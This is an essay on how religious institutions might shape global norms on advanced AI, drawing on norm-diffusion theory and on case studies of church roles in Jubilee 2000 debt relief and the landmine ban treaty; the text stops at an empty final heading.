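# What religious institutions can and cannot contribute to global norms on advanced AI

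## How does a global norm form, and where do religious institutions come in?

Religious institutions have already taken positions on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary set of principles. Churches and interfaith bodies have since issued their own declarations, and in 2026 the Pope addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal teaching letter that is authoritative for Catholics but not binding on anyone else. Much of this applies to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors.

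Very few religious institutions can make law, and none builds the leading AI systems, so they can influence AI mainly by shaping norms, the shared expectations about how states, companies or people ought to behave. Churches have tried to shape norms before, in the campaigns for debt relief, a ban on landmines and action on climate change. Judging what they achieved, and what they might achieve on AI, requires some terms from political science and the evaluation of aid programmes.

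### What is a norm?

The standard account of how international norms develop comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. The paper defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a habit. If most people in a town take the same road to work, that is a habit, because nobody disapproves of those who take another.

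Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications as evidence of one. A government that breaks a norm it recognises tends to justify itself, as the United States did when it explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea. They also distinguish the existence of a norm from actual behaviour, because a state can accept a norm and still violate it.

Norms often come with written pledges, treaties or laws. A voluntary pledge, such as the Rome Call, is a public promise, and the only penalty for breaking it is usually a damaged reputation. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it, normally once a set number have done so. A domestic law binds people and companies within one state, whose courts can enforce it. Any of these can exist without a corresponding norm, as when a state ratifies a treaty and then ignores it.

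Finnemore and Sikkink argue that writing a norm into international rules helps it spread, because the rules settle what counts as a violation and how other states should respond. Such rules are not required, however, since votes for women began to spread quickly before any international rule provided for them.

### How does a norm spread?

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, and women's suffrage is one of their main examples.

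In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. A norm entrepreneur is a person or body that promotes a new norm before most others accept it. For women's suffrage this stage lasted more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference in the United States in 1848 to 1930, by which time twenty countries had given women the vote. None of them did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home.

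The second stage is the norm cascade, in which many states adopt a norm quickly, partly because others have. Some 48 countries adopted women's suffrage in the twenty years after 1930, including countries that faced no domestic pressure to do so. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to a wish for legitimacy, to conformity with other states, and to leaders' desire to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them.

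In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted. Few governments today would think of debating whether women should vote.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, however many others adopt it. For advanced AI, the critical states would presumably be the few countries where the leading developers work.

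The model describes past norms better than it predicts new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink say that researchers have no theory of why tipping happens and no way to specify beforehand when it will. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement against alcohol didn't, though it involved many of the same people as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. One explanation, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, is that norms spread best when they concern legal equality or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where the chain from cause to harm is short.

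The model also centres on states, but private companies build most advanced AI. Finnemore and Sikkink do allow for campaigns that bypass governments, and give the example of environmental activists who lobbied McDonald's directly over its clamshell sandwich containers.

### What kinds of religious institution are there?

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has a legal position that no other religious body shares. It is distinct from Vatican City, the small state over which it is sovereign, and can itself exchange ambassadors and make treaties. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026), 184 states maintain diplomatic relations with it, as do the European Union and the Sovereign Military Order of Malta. The People's Republic of China, where several leading AI developers are based, has no diplomatic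 relations with it.

The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations (UN) since 1964. The General Assembly defined its rights in a July 2004 resolution, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. The Holy See may speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers and circulate documents, but it may not vote or put forward candidates in the Assembly.

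At UN conferences open to all states, the Holy See has the same rights as a member state, including a vote, according to a note by the Secretary-General of the United Nations (2004). So it could vote on an AI treaty at such a conference, but could only speak about an AI resolution in the General Assembly. It can also join treaties, and those it has joined include the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Geneva Conventions.

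National churches and denominations, such as the Church of England or the Southern Baptist Convention in the United States, have no such standing abroad. They do have members who vote, and often long-standing contacts with legislators in their own country. Church leaders' authority over congregations varies a great deal. A Catholic bishop can instruct a parish priest, but a Baptist convention has no power to command an independent congregation.

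Councils bring churches or religions together without governing them. The largest Christian one is the World Council of Churches (WCC), whose 356 member churches represent more than half a billion Christians, according to its review of 2025, *Walking Toward Unity* (2026). Most Orthodox churches belong to it, along with many Anglican, Lutheran, Methodist and other Protestant ones. The Catholic Church does not, though it has had a joint working group with the WCC for 60 years. The WCC is a fellowship that issues no orders to its members (Digital Watch, *World Council of Churches*), so a member church is free to disregard its declarations.

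Religions for Peace does similar work across religions. It began in 1970, when fear of nuclear war brought religious leaders together, and its next world assembly is due in 2027 (Religions for Peace, 2026). It has nearly 100 national interreligious councils. Bodies like this are a natural source of interfaith statements, which are declarations signed by representatives of two or more religions.

Faith-based aid agencies, such as Islamic Relief and the Catholic network Caritas, have professional staff and run projects on the ground. Like other non-governmental organisations (NGOs), they can apply for consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council. This status lets them enter UN premises, make statements at meetings and organise events. The status has become harder to get. The International Service for Human Rights reported in 2026 that the committee reviewing applications had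 approved only 5% of the organisations waiting for a decision at its latest session, a record low.

Access is also uneven between religions. A University of Kent study from about 2014 found that religious groups made up less than 8% of the organisations with consultative status at the UN, according to Christian Today's *More non-Christian representation at UN needed, say researchers*. Most of those groups were Christian. Lack of funding held back Hindu and Buddhist organisations, according to The Independent's *Christianity dominates United Nations, concludes study*, while the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of states, often represented Muslim groups. The figures are old, but they are a reason for caution about describing a "religious voice" at the UN.

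Finally, individual clergy and theologians speak only for themselves unless an institution has appointed them to do more, so they can be quicker and blunter than a council.

### How could they influence a norm?

Moral framing means describing an issue so that people see it as a matter of right and wrong. The choice of words can decide whether a campaign makes progress. Finnemore and Sikkink mention that opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway when people called the practice "female circumcision".

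A similar argument is under way about the word "alignment", which in AI research means making a system pursue the goals and values its developers intend. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* on AI, Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of science and religion with degrees in computer science and mathematics, asked whose values the systems would be aligned with. She urged religious leaders to speak out "often and loudly" so that the systems would not be aligned with the developers' values alone.

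Religious leaders can also give elite cues, which are signals from trusted leaders that people use to form opinions on matters they know little about. Such cues seem well suited to AI, since few churchgoers have studied it. But a cue has to reach them, and a contrary one from a politician they trust may cancel it.

Congregations meet regularly, own buildings and keep lists of members, so they can easily collect signatures or fill a public meeting. If the suffrage pattern holds more generally, such domestic pressure matters most before the tipping point, when governments have little other reason to act.

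A religious body can sometimes play a quieter role by bringing together opponents who would not accept invitations from each other. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian who spoke at the same webinar, thought that religious institutions could offer trusted spaces for discussing AI where people are sceptical of it, but worried that these conversations would happen apart from the corporations building the technology. That is a serious limit, because a meeting without the developers cannot produce an agreement with them.

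Diplomacy is the Holy See's particular strength, but other religious bodies practise it too. In 2025, leaders of the World Council of Churches met the presidents of South Korea and Egypt and a Chinese vice minister responsible for religious affairs.

Aid workers and parish clergy can testify to how a policy affects people whom officials rarely meet, because they are there to see it. Delio made this point about AI, noting that religious traditions have wide networks among marginalised populations. It fits what Finnemore and Sikkink say about advocacy networks in general, which can seldom coerce a powerful state but can offer information, and access to the media and decision-makers who might act on it.

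The remaining route is investment. Churches, religious orders and clergy pension funds own shares, and shareholders can question management, propose resolutions and vote on them. Voting is a weaker tool where a company's founders control most of the votes. Shareholders can also divest, or sell their shares in protest, but another investor normally buys them, so the company loses little capital and most of the pressure comes from publicity.

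Institutions may combine these routes or work with each other. David Barstow, a WCC commissioner, suggested at the webinar that religious voices would be strongest if they all spoke "together and similarly at the same time". But a joint text would probably lose some effectiveness, because texts that many religions can sign tend to be general and, according to some of the research that Finnemore and Sikkink review, clear and specific norms are more effective than ambiguous ones.

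### How can anyone tell whether it worked?

When a government adopts a rule that a church had asked for, the church may have caused the change, sped it up, or made no difference.

Aid agencies face this problem constantly and have developed terms for it. The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published by the OECD and the Islamic Development Bank, defines outputs as the products and services that result from an activity and are within the control of the team carrying it out. It defines outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs.

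A speech is an output, since the speaker decides whether to give it. A signature on a pledge is slightly harder to classify because someone else has to agree to sign, but it is still an output. The purpose of the pledge is to change conduct, and a company may sign because the pledge requires nothing it does not already do. Some signers may be ethics-washing, which means using ethical commitments for reputation while leaving their conduct unchanged. If a company later departs from the pledge and feels obliged to explain why, that would be a sign that a norm had begun to form.

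Records of meetings need to be interpreted with the same care. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about environmental NGOs, observe that studies have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) sets a stricter test, under which an NGO has influence when it intentionally passes on information that alters negotiators' behaviour. In Johannesburg in June 2025, a journalist asked WCC leaders whether the world was listening to them. Under Betsill and Corell's test, a list of the presidents they have met could not answer that question.

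A church can meet the test without having acted alone. Attribution, in the OECD/IsDB sense, is a causal link between a change and a specific activity, and other causes may have contributed. An activity also makes a difference if the change would have happened anyway but the activity brought it sooner, on a larger scale or in a better form.

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a religious institution influenced a norm. Timing can rule out a claim of influence, since a statement cannot have caused an earlier decision, but it cannot establish one. Documents are stronger evidence, particularly if drafts show a phrase or demand moving from a religious text into an official one, although both may have borrowed it from a third source. Testimony from decision-makers can reveal motives that no document records. Testimony needs some discounting, however, because politicians risk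 little by crediting a religious leader and campaigners like to believe they had influence.

Comparison cases can help with the remaining uncertainty. If similar countries or companies came under no religious pressure and changed just as much, the pressure probably did little. All of this evidence helps in estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action. Nobody can observe it, and it is especially hard to estimate for large campaigns, because unions, scientists, charities and friendly governments were usually pushing in the same direction. Research on lobbying offers limited help. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015), which uses a survey of more than 400 NGOs, notes broad agreement that such groups sometimes succeed and much less agreement about what makes them effective.

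An invented example shows how the evidence fits together. An AI company signs a religious pledge in March and publishes a new safety policy in November. Before crediting the pledge, a researcher would want to know:

- whether the company was already drafting the policy in March;
- whether a new law required it;
- whether the policy contains anything that appears in the pledge and not in the law;
- what the staff who wrote it say about their reasons;
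- what rival companies that did not sign were doing in the same months.

If the rivals published much the same policy that autumn, the pledge probably made little difference.

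## What did churches contribute to debt relief?

Jubilee 2000 was an international campaign of the late 1990s to cancel debts that the world's poorest countries could not repay. It took its name and its main argument from the Bible, and churches supplied many of its supporters. Political scientist Joshua Busby's *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007) quotes two economists who considered it by far the most successful movement against world poverty in rich countries for many years. Creditors cancelled a great deal of debt, but they had started before the campaign gathered strength, so it is harder to establish how much of this was due to the churches.

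### How did the campaign unfold?

The Book of Leviticus describes a jubilee every fiftieth year, when the Israelites were to forgive debts and free their slaves (Christianity Today, *Jubilee 2000 grassroots activism delivers debt relief*, 2000). In the early 1990s Martin Dent, a professor at Keele University in England, thought of marking the millennium with a jubilee for poor countries. He began with his own students and soon attracted Christian Aid, the World Development Movement and other British charities. The campaign, Jubilee 2000, formally began in April 1996.

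That October, creditors agreed on a scheme of their own, the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative, run by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's *Debt Relief Under the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative* (2023) describes its two stages. At the "decision point", the boards of both institutions decide that a country is eligible, and creditors commit to reducing its debt to a level it can sustain. The country receives the full relief only at the "completion point", after it has kept to its IMF and World Bank programmes and carried out agreed reforms. According to the Jesuit magazine *America*, campaigners thought the scheme was too small and too late, and booed when the IMF unveiled it. By July 1998 only Uganda had reached the completion point.

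The campaign's best-known protest took place on 16 May 1998 in Birmingham, where leaders of the G8 (the G7 group of large industrialised democracies, plus Russia) were meeting. More than 50,000 people formed a seven-mile human chain around the city. *Britain* (1998), a report by the Anglican Communion's news service (ACNS), described the organisers as a coalition of 70 agencies and reported that ten Anglican bishops joined the chain, along with members of many denominations and trade unions. According to Pettifor's *The economic bondage of debt and the birth of a new movement*, the organisers chose a chain because it could stand for both slavery and the links between people, and because they hoped it would change the usual dynamics between a large protest and the authorities.

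The Independent reported that Clare Short, the British minister for international development, collected boxes of petitions with 1.5 million signatures at the city's cathedral. The worldwide petition eventually reached 24 million signatures, according to Pettifor's own website, Advocacy International.

In November 1998, campaigners from different countries met in Rome and agreed to demand, at minimum, a one-off cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts by the end of 2000, through a fair and transparent process. Pope John Paul II announced his support for debt relief in January 1999, and President Clinton proposed a plan in March. At the Cologne summit in June, with 30,000 protesters outside, the G7 countries agreed to widen the HIPC Initiative. They promised about $27 billion in new relief and made it easier to qualify by lowering the threshold for unsustainable debt from 200%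 to 250% of a country's annual exports to 150%.

The American share of this money depended on Congress, and other creditors hesitated to pay while that share was in doubt. In October 2000 Congress appropriated $435 million. Five years later, after another public campaign and a strong push by the British government, the G8 and the lending institutions agreed on the Multilateral Debt Relief Initiative. It cancels all eligible debts to the IMF, the World Bank and the African Development Fund for countries that complete the HIPC process.

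The two initiatives have together relieved 37 countries, 31 of them in Africa, of more than $100 billion in debt, according to the World Bank's *Relieving the World's Poorest Countries of Unmanageable Debt Burdens*. Somalia was the latest to finish, in December 2023.

### Why did a religious argument persuade legislators?

Busby examined when governments act for moral reasons. He argues that a campaign is most likely to succeed when the policy costs little, the argument fits values that people in the country already hold, and the policy has the support of "policy gatekeepers", the people with enough power to block or delay a decision. A good argument can connect the policy to something the gatekeepers already care about, without having to give them new values.

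In the United States, an unusually large number of people could have held up the money, including the president, the treasury secretary and the chairs of several congressional committees. Campaigners therefore used different arguments with different people. Larry Summers, the treasury secretary, accepted the financial case and thought it "phony" to keep lending to countries so they could repay old loans. John Kasich and Jim Leach, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, also responded more to practical arguments than to religious ones.

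The religious argument persuaded some of the most conservative members of Congress. Spencer Bachus, an Alabama Republican whose subcommittee could have stopped the bill, called it a "gift of life" to mark 2,000 years since the birth of Christ. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had long compared foreign aid to throwing money down ratholes. He backed debt relief after a meeting in September 2000 at which the singer Bono talked about the biblical jubilee. Bono said that Helms had wept, though Busby warns that this may be apocryphal. A former member of Helms's staff said that Christian conservatives had reached the senator before Bono did, and that Helms's support could sway up to 25 of the most conservative senators.

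Other members of Congress who could block the measure gave way under pressure. The television evangelist Pat Robertson asked viewers in Texas to contact their senator, Phil Gramm, who opposed it. Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for foreign aid spending, complained of facing "the pope and every missionary in the world". He later told Busby that churches in members' districts were criticizing them heavily. Callahan's account is useful evidence because, as an opponent, he had less reason than a campaigner to exaggerate what the churches did.

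In July 2000 the House voted 216 to 211 for an amendment that added $155 million for the HIPC trust fund. Twenty-six Republicans, including several religious conservatives, voted for it. The amendment would have failed if three of them had voted against it.

The campaign needed only to persuade a few well-placed people and prompt a modest number of letters from churchgoers, on an issue that most legislators knew little about. It did not win by threatening to vote anyone out. Its national rally in April 2000 drew only 6,000 people, and Summers said that the administration could have declined to act without political disaster.

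Busby also compared the G7 countries. He used each country's share of the debts that poor countries owed to G7 governments to estimate cost, and the proportion of people who described themselves as religious in the World Values Survey to estimate how well a religious argument would fit. He called cases with low costs and a good fit "cheap moral action", and those with high costs and a good fit "costly moral action". He expected hostility where costs were high and the fit was poor.

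| Country | Share of debts owed to the G7 | Describe themselves as religious | Busby's category | Promised to cancel all debts owed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.8% | 82.5% | Cheap moral action | September 1999 |
| United Kingdom | 6.8% | 51.5% | Cheap moral action | December 1999 |
| Italy | 9.5% | 84.6% | Cheap moral action | February 2000 |
| Canada | 1.6% | 73.4% | Cheap moral action | March 2000 |
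| Germany | 14.6% | 63.7% (west), 31.3% (east) | Costly moral action | April 2000 |
| France | 28.9% | 49.97% | Hostility | April 2000 |
| Japan | 24.8% | 26.0% | Hostility | April 2000 |

The four countries with the smallest shares of the debt were the first four to promise full cancellation, so debt share alone predicts the dates as well as Busby's theory, which adds religion. Small margins also decide some of his classifications. He drew his dividing lines at 50% for religion and 14.3% for debt, so France counts as a poor fit by 0.03 of a percentage point and Germany as a high-cost case by 0.3. Busby argues that the general pattern matters more than the exact thresholds. Even so, with only seven countries to compare, his interviews with American officials are better evidence of religious influence than the comparison.

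Japan shows how a country could come to support debt relief without any religious persuasion. Its finance ministry disliked cancelling debts, partly because it believed that Japanese loans had helped Malaysia, Thailand and other Asian countries to grow. Activists and other governments presented debt relief as a test of Japan's contribution to the international community. Takehiko Nakao, a senior ministry official, told Busby that Japan tends to support an initiative if all the other G7 countries do. Finnemore and Sikkink describe this kind of conformity in norm cascades. Churches could therefore have had some indirect effect on Japan by helping to persuade the United States.

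### Would creditors have cancelled the debts anyway?

Creditors had good financial reasons to write off some of the debt. The Catholic magazine Commonweal acknowledged that "more than morality" made relief palatable, since much of the debt was unpayable. According to an account published by the Hoover Institution, Bono and the economist Jeffrey Sachs, both campaigners for relief, argued at a meeting that poor countries could never realistically repay, and that the interest they owed was keeping out new finance for sound investments. Some economists added that large debts discouraged private investment because investors expected governments to tax their profits to pay creditors.

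These arguments explain why relief was acceptable, but not why creditors expanded it in 1999. The debts had been just as hard to repay three years earlier, and the original scheme had hardly had time to work. Busby concludes that the expansion was not inevitable.

Churches contributed little to the scheme itself. Busby calls the 1996 version "primarily a top-down affair", and gives most of the credit to Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's finance minister, and James Wolfensohn, the president of the World Bank. Some later changes also had political causes. Germany's resistance softened after Gerhard Schröder became chancellor in late 1998. Busby says the campaign was "needed least where it was strongest", in Britain, because Clarke's successor, Gordon Brown, already supported debt relief.

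The churches' contribution is hard to separate from that of their secular allies. Oxfam lobbied for debt relief, and trade unionists joined the human chain in Birmingham. The rock star Bono won over Senator Jesse Helms, though he used a biblical argument to do it. Church groups and church-linked charities supplied most of the protesters at Birmingham and Cologne. Christianity Today quoted Bread for the World, an American campaigning group, as saying that churches and individuals were "the real story" behind the movement's success, but the group was part of the campaign and had an interest in saying so.

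Before Jubilee 2000, religious groups and development charities in the United States formed two coalitions on debt, in 1985 and 1991. Both dissolved, partly because activists could not find a "handle" for influencing policymakers. Church involvement was therefore not enough by itself. Jubilee 2000 added a biblical theme that conservatives recognised and a memorable deadline, but it also benefited from an existing scheme that only needed to be expanded.

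The evidence best supports the view that churches made debt relief larger and quicker, especially by helping to get the money through Congress. On the tenth anniversary of the Birmingham protest, Guyana's president, Bharrat Jagdeo, told the Birmingham Post that the protest had set off a chain reaction "hastening debt relief" for countries including his own. Busby goes further and says that Jubilee 2000 moved donors to more than double the relief on offer, but that figure is for the whole campaign, and nobody has isolated the churches' share.

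### Did the benefits last?

Debt relief made a difference to public budgets. Before the HIPC Initiative, eligible countries spent slightly more on servicing their debts than on health and education combined, according to the IMF. They later spent about five times as much on health, education and other social services as on debt. In the 36 countries that had completed the process by early 2023, debt payments fell by about 1.5 percentage points of GDP between 2001 and 2015.

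But the relief did not change how countries borrow, and their debts have grown again. ThePrint reported that many governments turned to more expensive private lenders once their old debts were gone, and that Chinese lending grew rapidly. More than 60 developing countries now spend at least a tenth of government revenue on interest, according to UN News (2025).

During the pandemic, the G20, a group of major economies, set up the Common Framework, a new process for restructuring such debts. Only Zambia, Ghana, Chad and Ethiopia have applied. Debt Justice's *Back to school* (2026), a British campaign appeal, says that all four are still in debt distress or at high risk of it. All four had already received full relief under the HIPC Initiative.

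### What did the 2025 jubilee achieve?

The Catholic Church normally holds a jubilee, or Holy Year, every 25 years. Catholic News Service's *Debt relief* reports that, for the 2025 jubilee, Pope Francis called on wealthy nations to forgive poor countries' debts, as John Paul II had done in 2000, and also asked for lasting reforms of the financial system. Africa Faith and Justice Network's *Jubilee Year of Hope* (2025) describes Caritas's "Turn Debt into Hope" campaign as a response to Francis's message.

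Francis also commissioned a plan from more than 30 experts, led by Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Martín Guzmán, a former economy minister of Argentina. Their plan, the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences' *The Jubilee Report* (2025), draws much more on economics than on scripture. It calls for a second HIPC Initiative and an end to IMF loans that countries use to pay off private creditors. Its most ambitious proposal is an international bankruptcy court for states, though it describes the challenges of building one as "immense". It also endorses a Spanish proposal for a "Jubilee Fund" (Miolene, 2025, *New Vatican-backed push for debt cancellation gains steam*).

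The commission's published report cannot have shaped the agreement for the United Nations conference on financing for development, which opened in Seville on 30 June 2025. Negotiators settled the text on 17 June (Ellmers, *Compromiso de Sevilla*, 2025), and the commission presented its report at the Vatican on 20 June (USCCB, *Finance experts launch report at Vatican on foreign debt relief*, 2025). The Pope's earlier appeals or private contacts between commission members and governments could have influenced the agreement, but so could years of pressure from indebted countries.

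Governments at Seville agreed to several useful but modest measures on debt, which Pham (2025), in *The Compromiso de Sevilla Marks a New Path for Development Finance*, lists. They include:

- a forum in which borrowing countries can coordinate;
- a global registry of debts, housed at the World Bank;
- a working group on responsible borrowing and lending;
- talks between governments at the UN on gaps in the system for handling debt crises.

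Alongside the agreement, some countries and development banks promised to let borrowers suspend payments during a crisis.

The conference did not adopt a second HIPC Initiative or a bankruptcy court, or promise the UN convention on debt that many developing countries and campaigners had wanted. The wording on UN talks survived, but Eurodad's *Ambitious UN Financing for Development outcome derailed by global north* says negotiators had stripped it of ambition. Even then, the European Union, Canada, Japan and South Korea dissociated themselves from it, and the United States had withdrawn from the negotiations. Jason Braganza of an African debt network told UN News that the document "did not start with much ambition and still managed to be watered down". The UN General Assembly endorsed the agreement that August in its resolution *Sevilla Commitment* (2025), by 158 votes to 2 with one abstention.

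Busby's conditions help explain why this jubilee achieved less. In 1997 governments and multilateral lenders held $148 billion of the $170 billion in long-term public debt that HIPC countries owed, so a few finance ministers could settle most of the matter if their legislatures agreed. Private creditors now hold a much larger share, as the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences acknowledges, and campaigners have no equivalent of Jesse Helms among bondholders to persuade on moral grounds. This jubilee also demanded more than Jubilee 2000, which had asked for a single act of forgiveness. It wanted a bankruptcy court that would permanently limit creditors' power.

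McNair (2026) argues in *The Debt Toll Booth* that proposals on debt need to match the scale of the problem and be achievable within existing political constraints. Some campaigners have already turned to the narrower target of changing British law. CAFOD, the Catholic aid agency for England and Wales, asks in *New global debt crisis and solutions* for legislation that would compel private creditors to offer relief. English and New York law govern most international government bonds, and Debt Justice estimates that English law governs nine in ten of private lenders' contracts with lower-income countries. The British Parliament could therefore pass a law covering most of those contracts without waiting for the UN.

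## What did religious groups contribute to the landmine ban?

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on or disturbs them, sometimes decades after a war has ended. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Religious groups played a smaller part in this ban than in debt relief, but their part is easier to identify. Secular organisations started the campaign and governments drafted the treaty, while religious groups brought survivors' testimony and a network of supporters to the campaign.

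### How did the treaty come about?

Governments restricted landmines before they banned them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement under which governments have since discussed autonomous weapons, included a protocol on how armies could use mines. *The Coward's War* (1991), a Human Rights Watch report on Cambodia, concluded that the protocol had failed to protect civilians and called for a ban.

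In October 1992 six organisations, none of them religious, formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The Nobel Prize website's history, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, lists them as Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Physicians for Human Rights, Human Rights Watch, Mines Advisory Group, Handicap International and Medico International.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is also secular despite its emblem, supplied medical evidence. Its surgeons wrote in medical journals about the growing number of amputees (Valcárcel Silvela, *Unorthodox and Historic*, 2024). Its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, argued that this harm far outweighed the limited military value of mines.

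Governments reviewed the CCW at meetings in Vienna in 1995 and Geneva in 1996. The meetings worked by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could block a ban, and they produced only a stricter protocol. Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. In the closing session, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that the challenge "horrified" even the governments most in favour of a ban. She thought they had to respond because they had already declared their support in public.

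The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa Process, took place outside the UN. A core group of ten countries, including Canada, Norway, Mexico and South Africa, promoted the process. Austria wrote the draft treaty and revised it after meetings in Vienna and Bonn. Ninety-seven states signed a declaration in Brussels in June 1997 that set out the main elements of a ban and accepted Austria's third draft as the starting point. Delegates met in Oslo in September and settled the text in under three weeks, under rules that allowed them to vote. Williams believes a consensus rule would have gutted the treaty.

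On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. It took effect on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it. Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point in May 1997, when about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban. Later treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons also came out of negotiations that the major military powers could not block.

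### What did religious groups do?

Religious groups' main contribution began in Cambodia. The Jesuit Refugee Service (JRS), a Catholic organisation, had worked since the early 1980s in refugee camps on the Thai border, where many people had lost limbs to mines. In 1991 it set up the Centre of the Dove, a training centre for disabled people near Phnom Penh. Four former soldiers from rival armies met there and in 1994 wrote an open letter begging the world to stop making and laying mines. JRS helped found the Cambodia Campaign to Ban Landmines, alongside survivors, a Buddhist peace movement and secular groups such as Handicap International. The campaign adopted the soldiers' letter as its call, according to its own history, *Ambassadors Before They Knew It* (Cole, Mullen and colleagues).

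One of the four soldiers, Tun Channareth, had lost both legs to a mine in 1982. He became one of the campaign's best-known speakers and accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf (Arms Control Today's *Getting to Know Tun Channareth*).

Denise Coghlan, an Australian nun who worked for JRS in Cambodia, wanted the whole Jesuit order to join the campaign. The order's superior general, Peter-Hans Kolvenbach, agreed in 1994. Valcárcel Silvela, who works for JRS, reports that it gave itself four tasks:

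- making sure that survivors could speak for themselves;
- working within national campaigns;
- asking Jesuit scholars to examine the ethics of mines;
- helping survivors in its own programmes.

JRS was a leading member of the national campaigns in Thailand, Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines as well as Cambodia. Its Rome office helped collect signatures, including Mother Teresa's. Church aid agencies, especially those in the Caritas network, were its allies, and Catholic Relief Services sponsored some of the Jesuits in the border camps.

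Survivors from Cambodia took their case to diplomats. Tun and other campaigners, including 11-year-old Song Kosal, travelled to the Vienna meeting in 1995, and the campaign presented nearly two million signatures. Religious workers sometimes helped survivors prepare their speeches. Coghlan and Sok Eng, another campaigner, talked with Tun to compose the speech he gave at an interfaith ceremony in Ottawa.

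Cambodia's Buddhists gave the campaign a popular following at home. Maha Ghosananda, a senior monk, led long peace walks through areas where fighting continued. The walks were for peace and reconciliation in general, and a landmine ban became one of their causes. On one walk, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Maha Ghosananda's Peace Revolution*, walkers heard artillery for most of 17 days and tens of thousands of villagers came out to greet them. That walk ended at a temple that sheltered hundreds of amputees. About 600 Cambodians took part in the 1995 walk, according to the Dhammayietra Center for Peace and Nonviolence's *Appeal by Dhamayietra 4 on the occasion of Visak Puja* (1995). In September 1995, Maha Ghosananda led the prayers at a ceremony to send off Cambodia's official delegation to Vienna, the Phnom Penh Post reported.

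In June 1995 the Cambodia Campaign hosted a conference in Phnom Penh for 400 people from more than 40 countries. Buddhist, Christian and Muslim leaders told the attendees that their faiths could not accept weapons that kept injuring civilians long after a war.

The Holy See's contribution was mainly diplomatic. Tun met Pope John Paul II in Rome in 1995, and the Pope issued a letter condemning landmines that year. The Holy See ratified the treaty in February 1998 and was one of the 40 parties whose ratifications brought it into force. But it had no mines to give up, and its example put little pressure on countries that had them. The World Council of Churches and Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement, also supported the ban.

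### How much of the treaty was due to them?

Religious groups did little to put the ban on the international agenda. More than 350 organisations had joined the campaign by the time Kolvenbach committed the Jesuits to it. Some religious workers were active earlier, and Jesuit Refugee Service's *Asia Pacific* dates the group's campaigning to 1990. But secular groups built the international coalition, and the ICRC had its own authority with governments.

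Religious groups had even less to do with drafting the treaty. The ICBL had a formal seat at the diplomatic meetings and played a large part in shaping the text, so its religious members had some indirect influence. But Austria wrote the successive drafts, and JRS had not made treaty law one of its four tasks.

The effect of the survivors' testimony is harder to judge. Diplomats heard it in Vienna and Geneva and still failed to agree on a ban. The treaty became possible when Canada set a deadline and moved the talks to a forum where opponents had no veto. Testimony may have helped persuade governments to take that step, especially since mines cause direct bodily harm, which Keck and Sikkink say helps a norm spread. But the evidence for this comes largely from campaigners, whereas the debt relief case has accounts from opponents such as Sonny Callahan.

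Cole and colleagues credit the Phnom Penh conference with leading to new national campaigns in ten countries, including Canada, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa. All four later joined the core group. If the conference did help to start these campaigns, its religious organisers helped build pressure on governments that turned out to be important to the ban. Their secular partners would also deserve credit, and the four governments had their own reasons for joining.

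In explaining why the campaign succeeded, Williams, its coordinator, stresses the expertise that NGOs gained from working in mined countries, frequent communication between members, personal contact with officials, and governments willing to act. She does not credit religious groups separately, and monks appear only in a photograph. Her essay is short and singles out few members of any kind, but it suggests that she did not see religion as the deciding factor.

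Secular groups could have done much of what the religious ones did. Handicap International and the ICRC worked with amputees too, and each took Song Kosal on some of her travels. But they would have found it harder to get an audience with the Pope or mobilise Cambodia's monks. The treaty would probably have come about without religious groups, though with a weaker campaign in Cambodia and perhaps in several other countries.

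### Has the ban worked?

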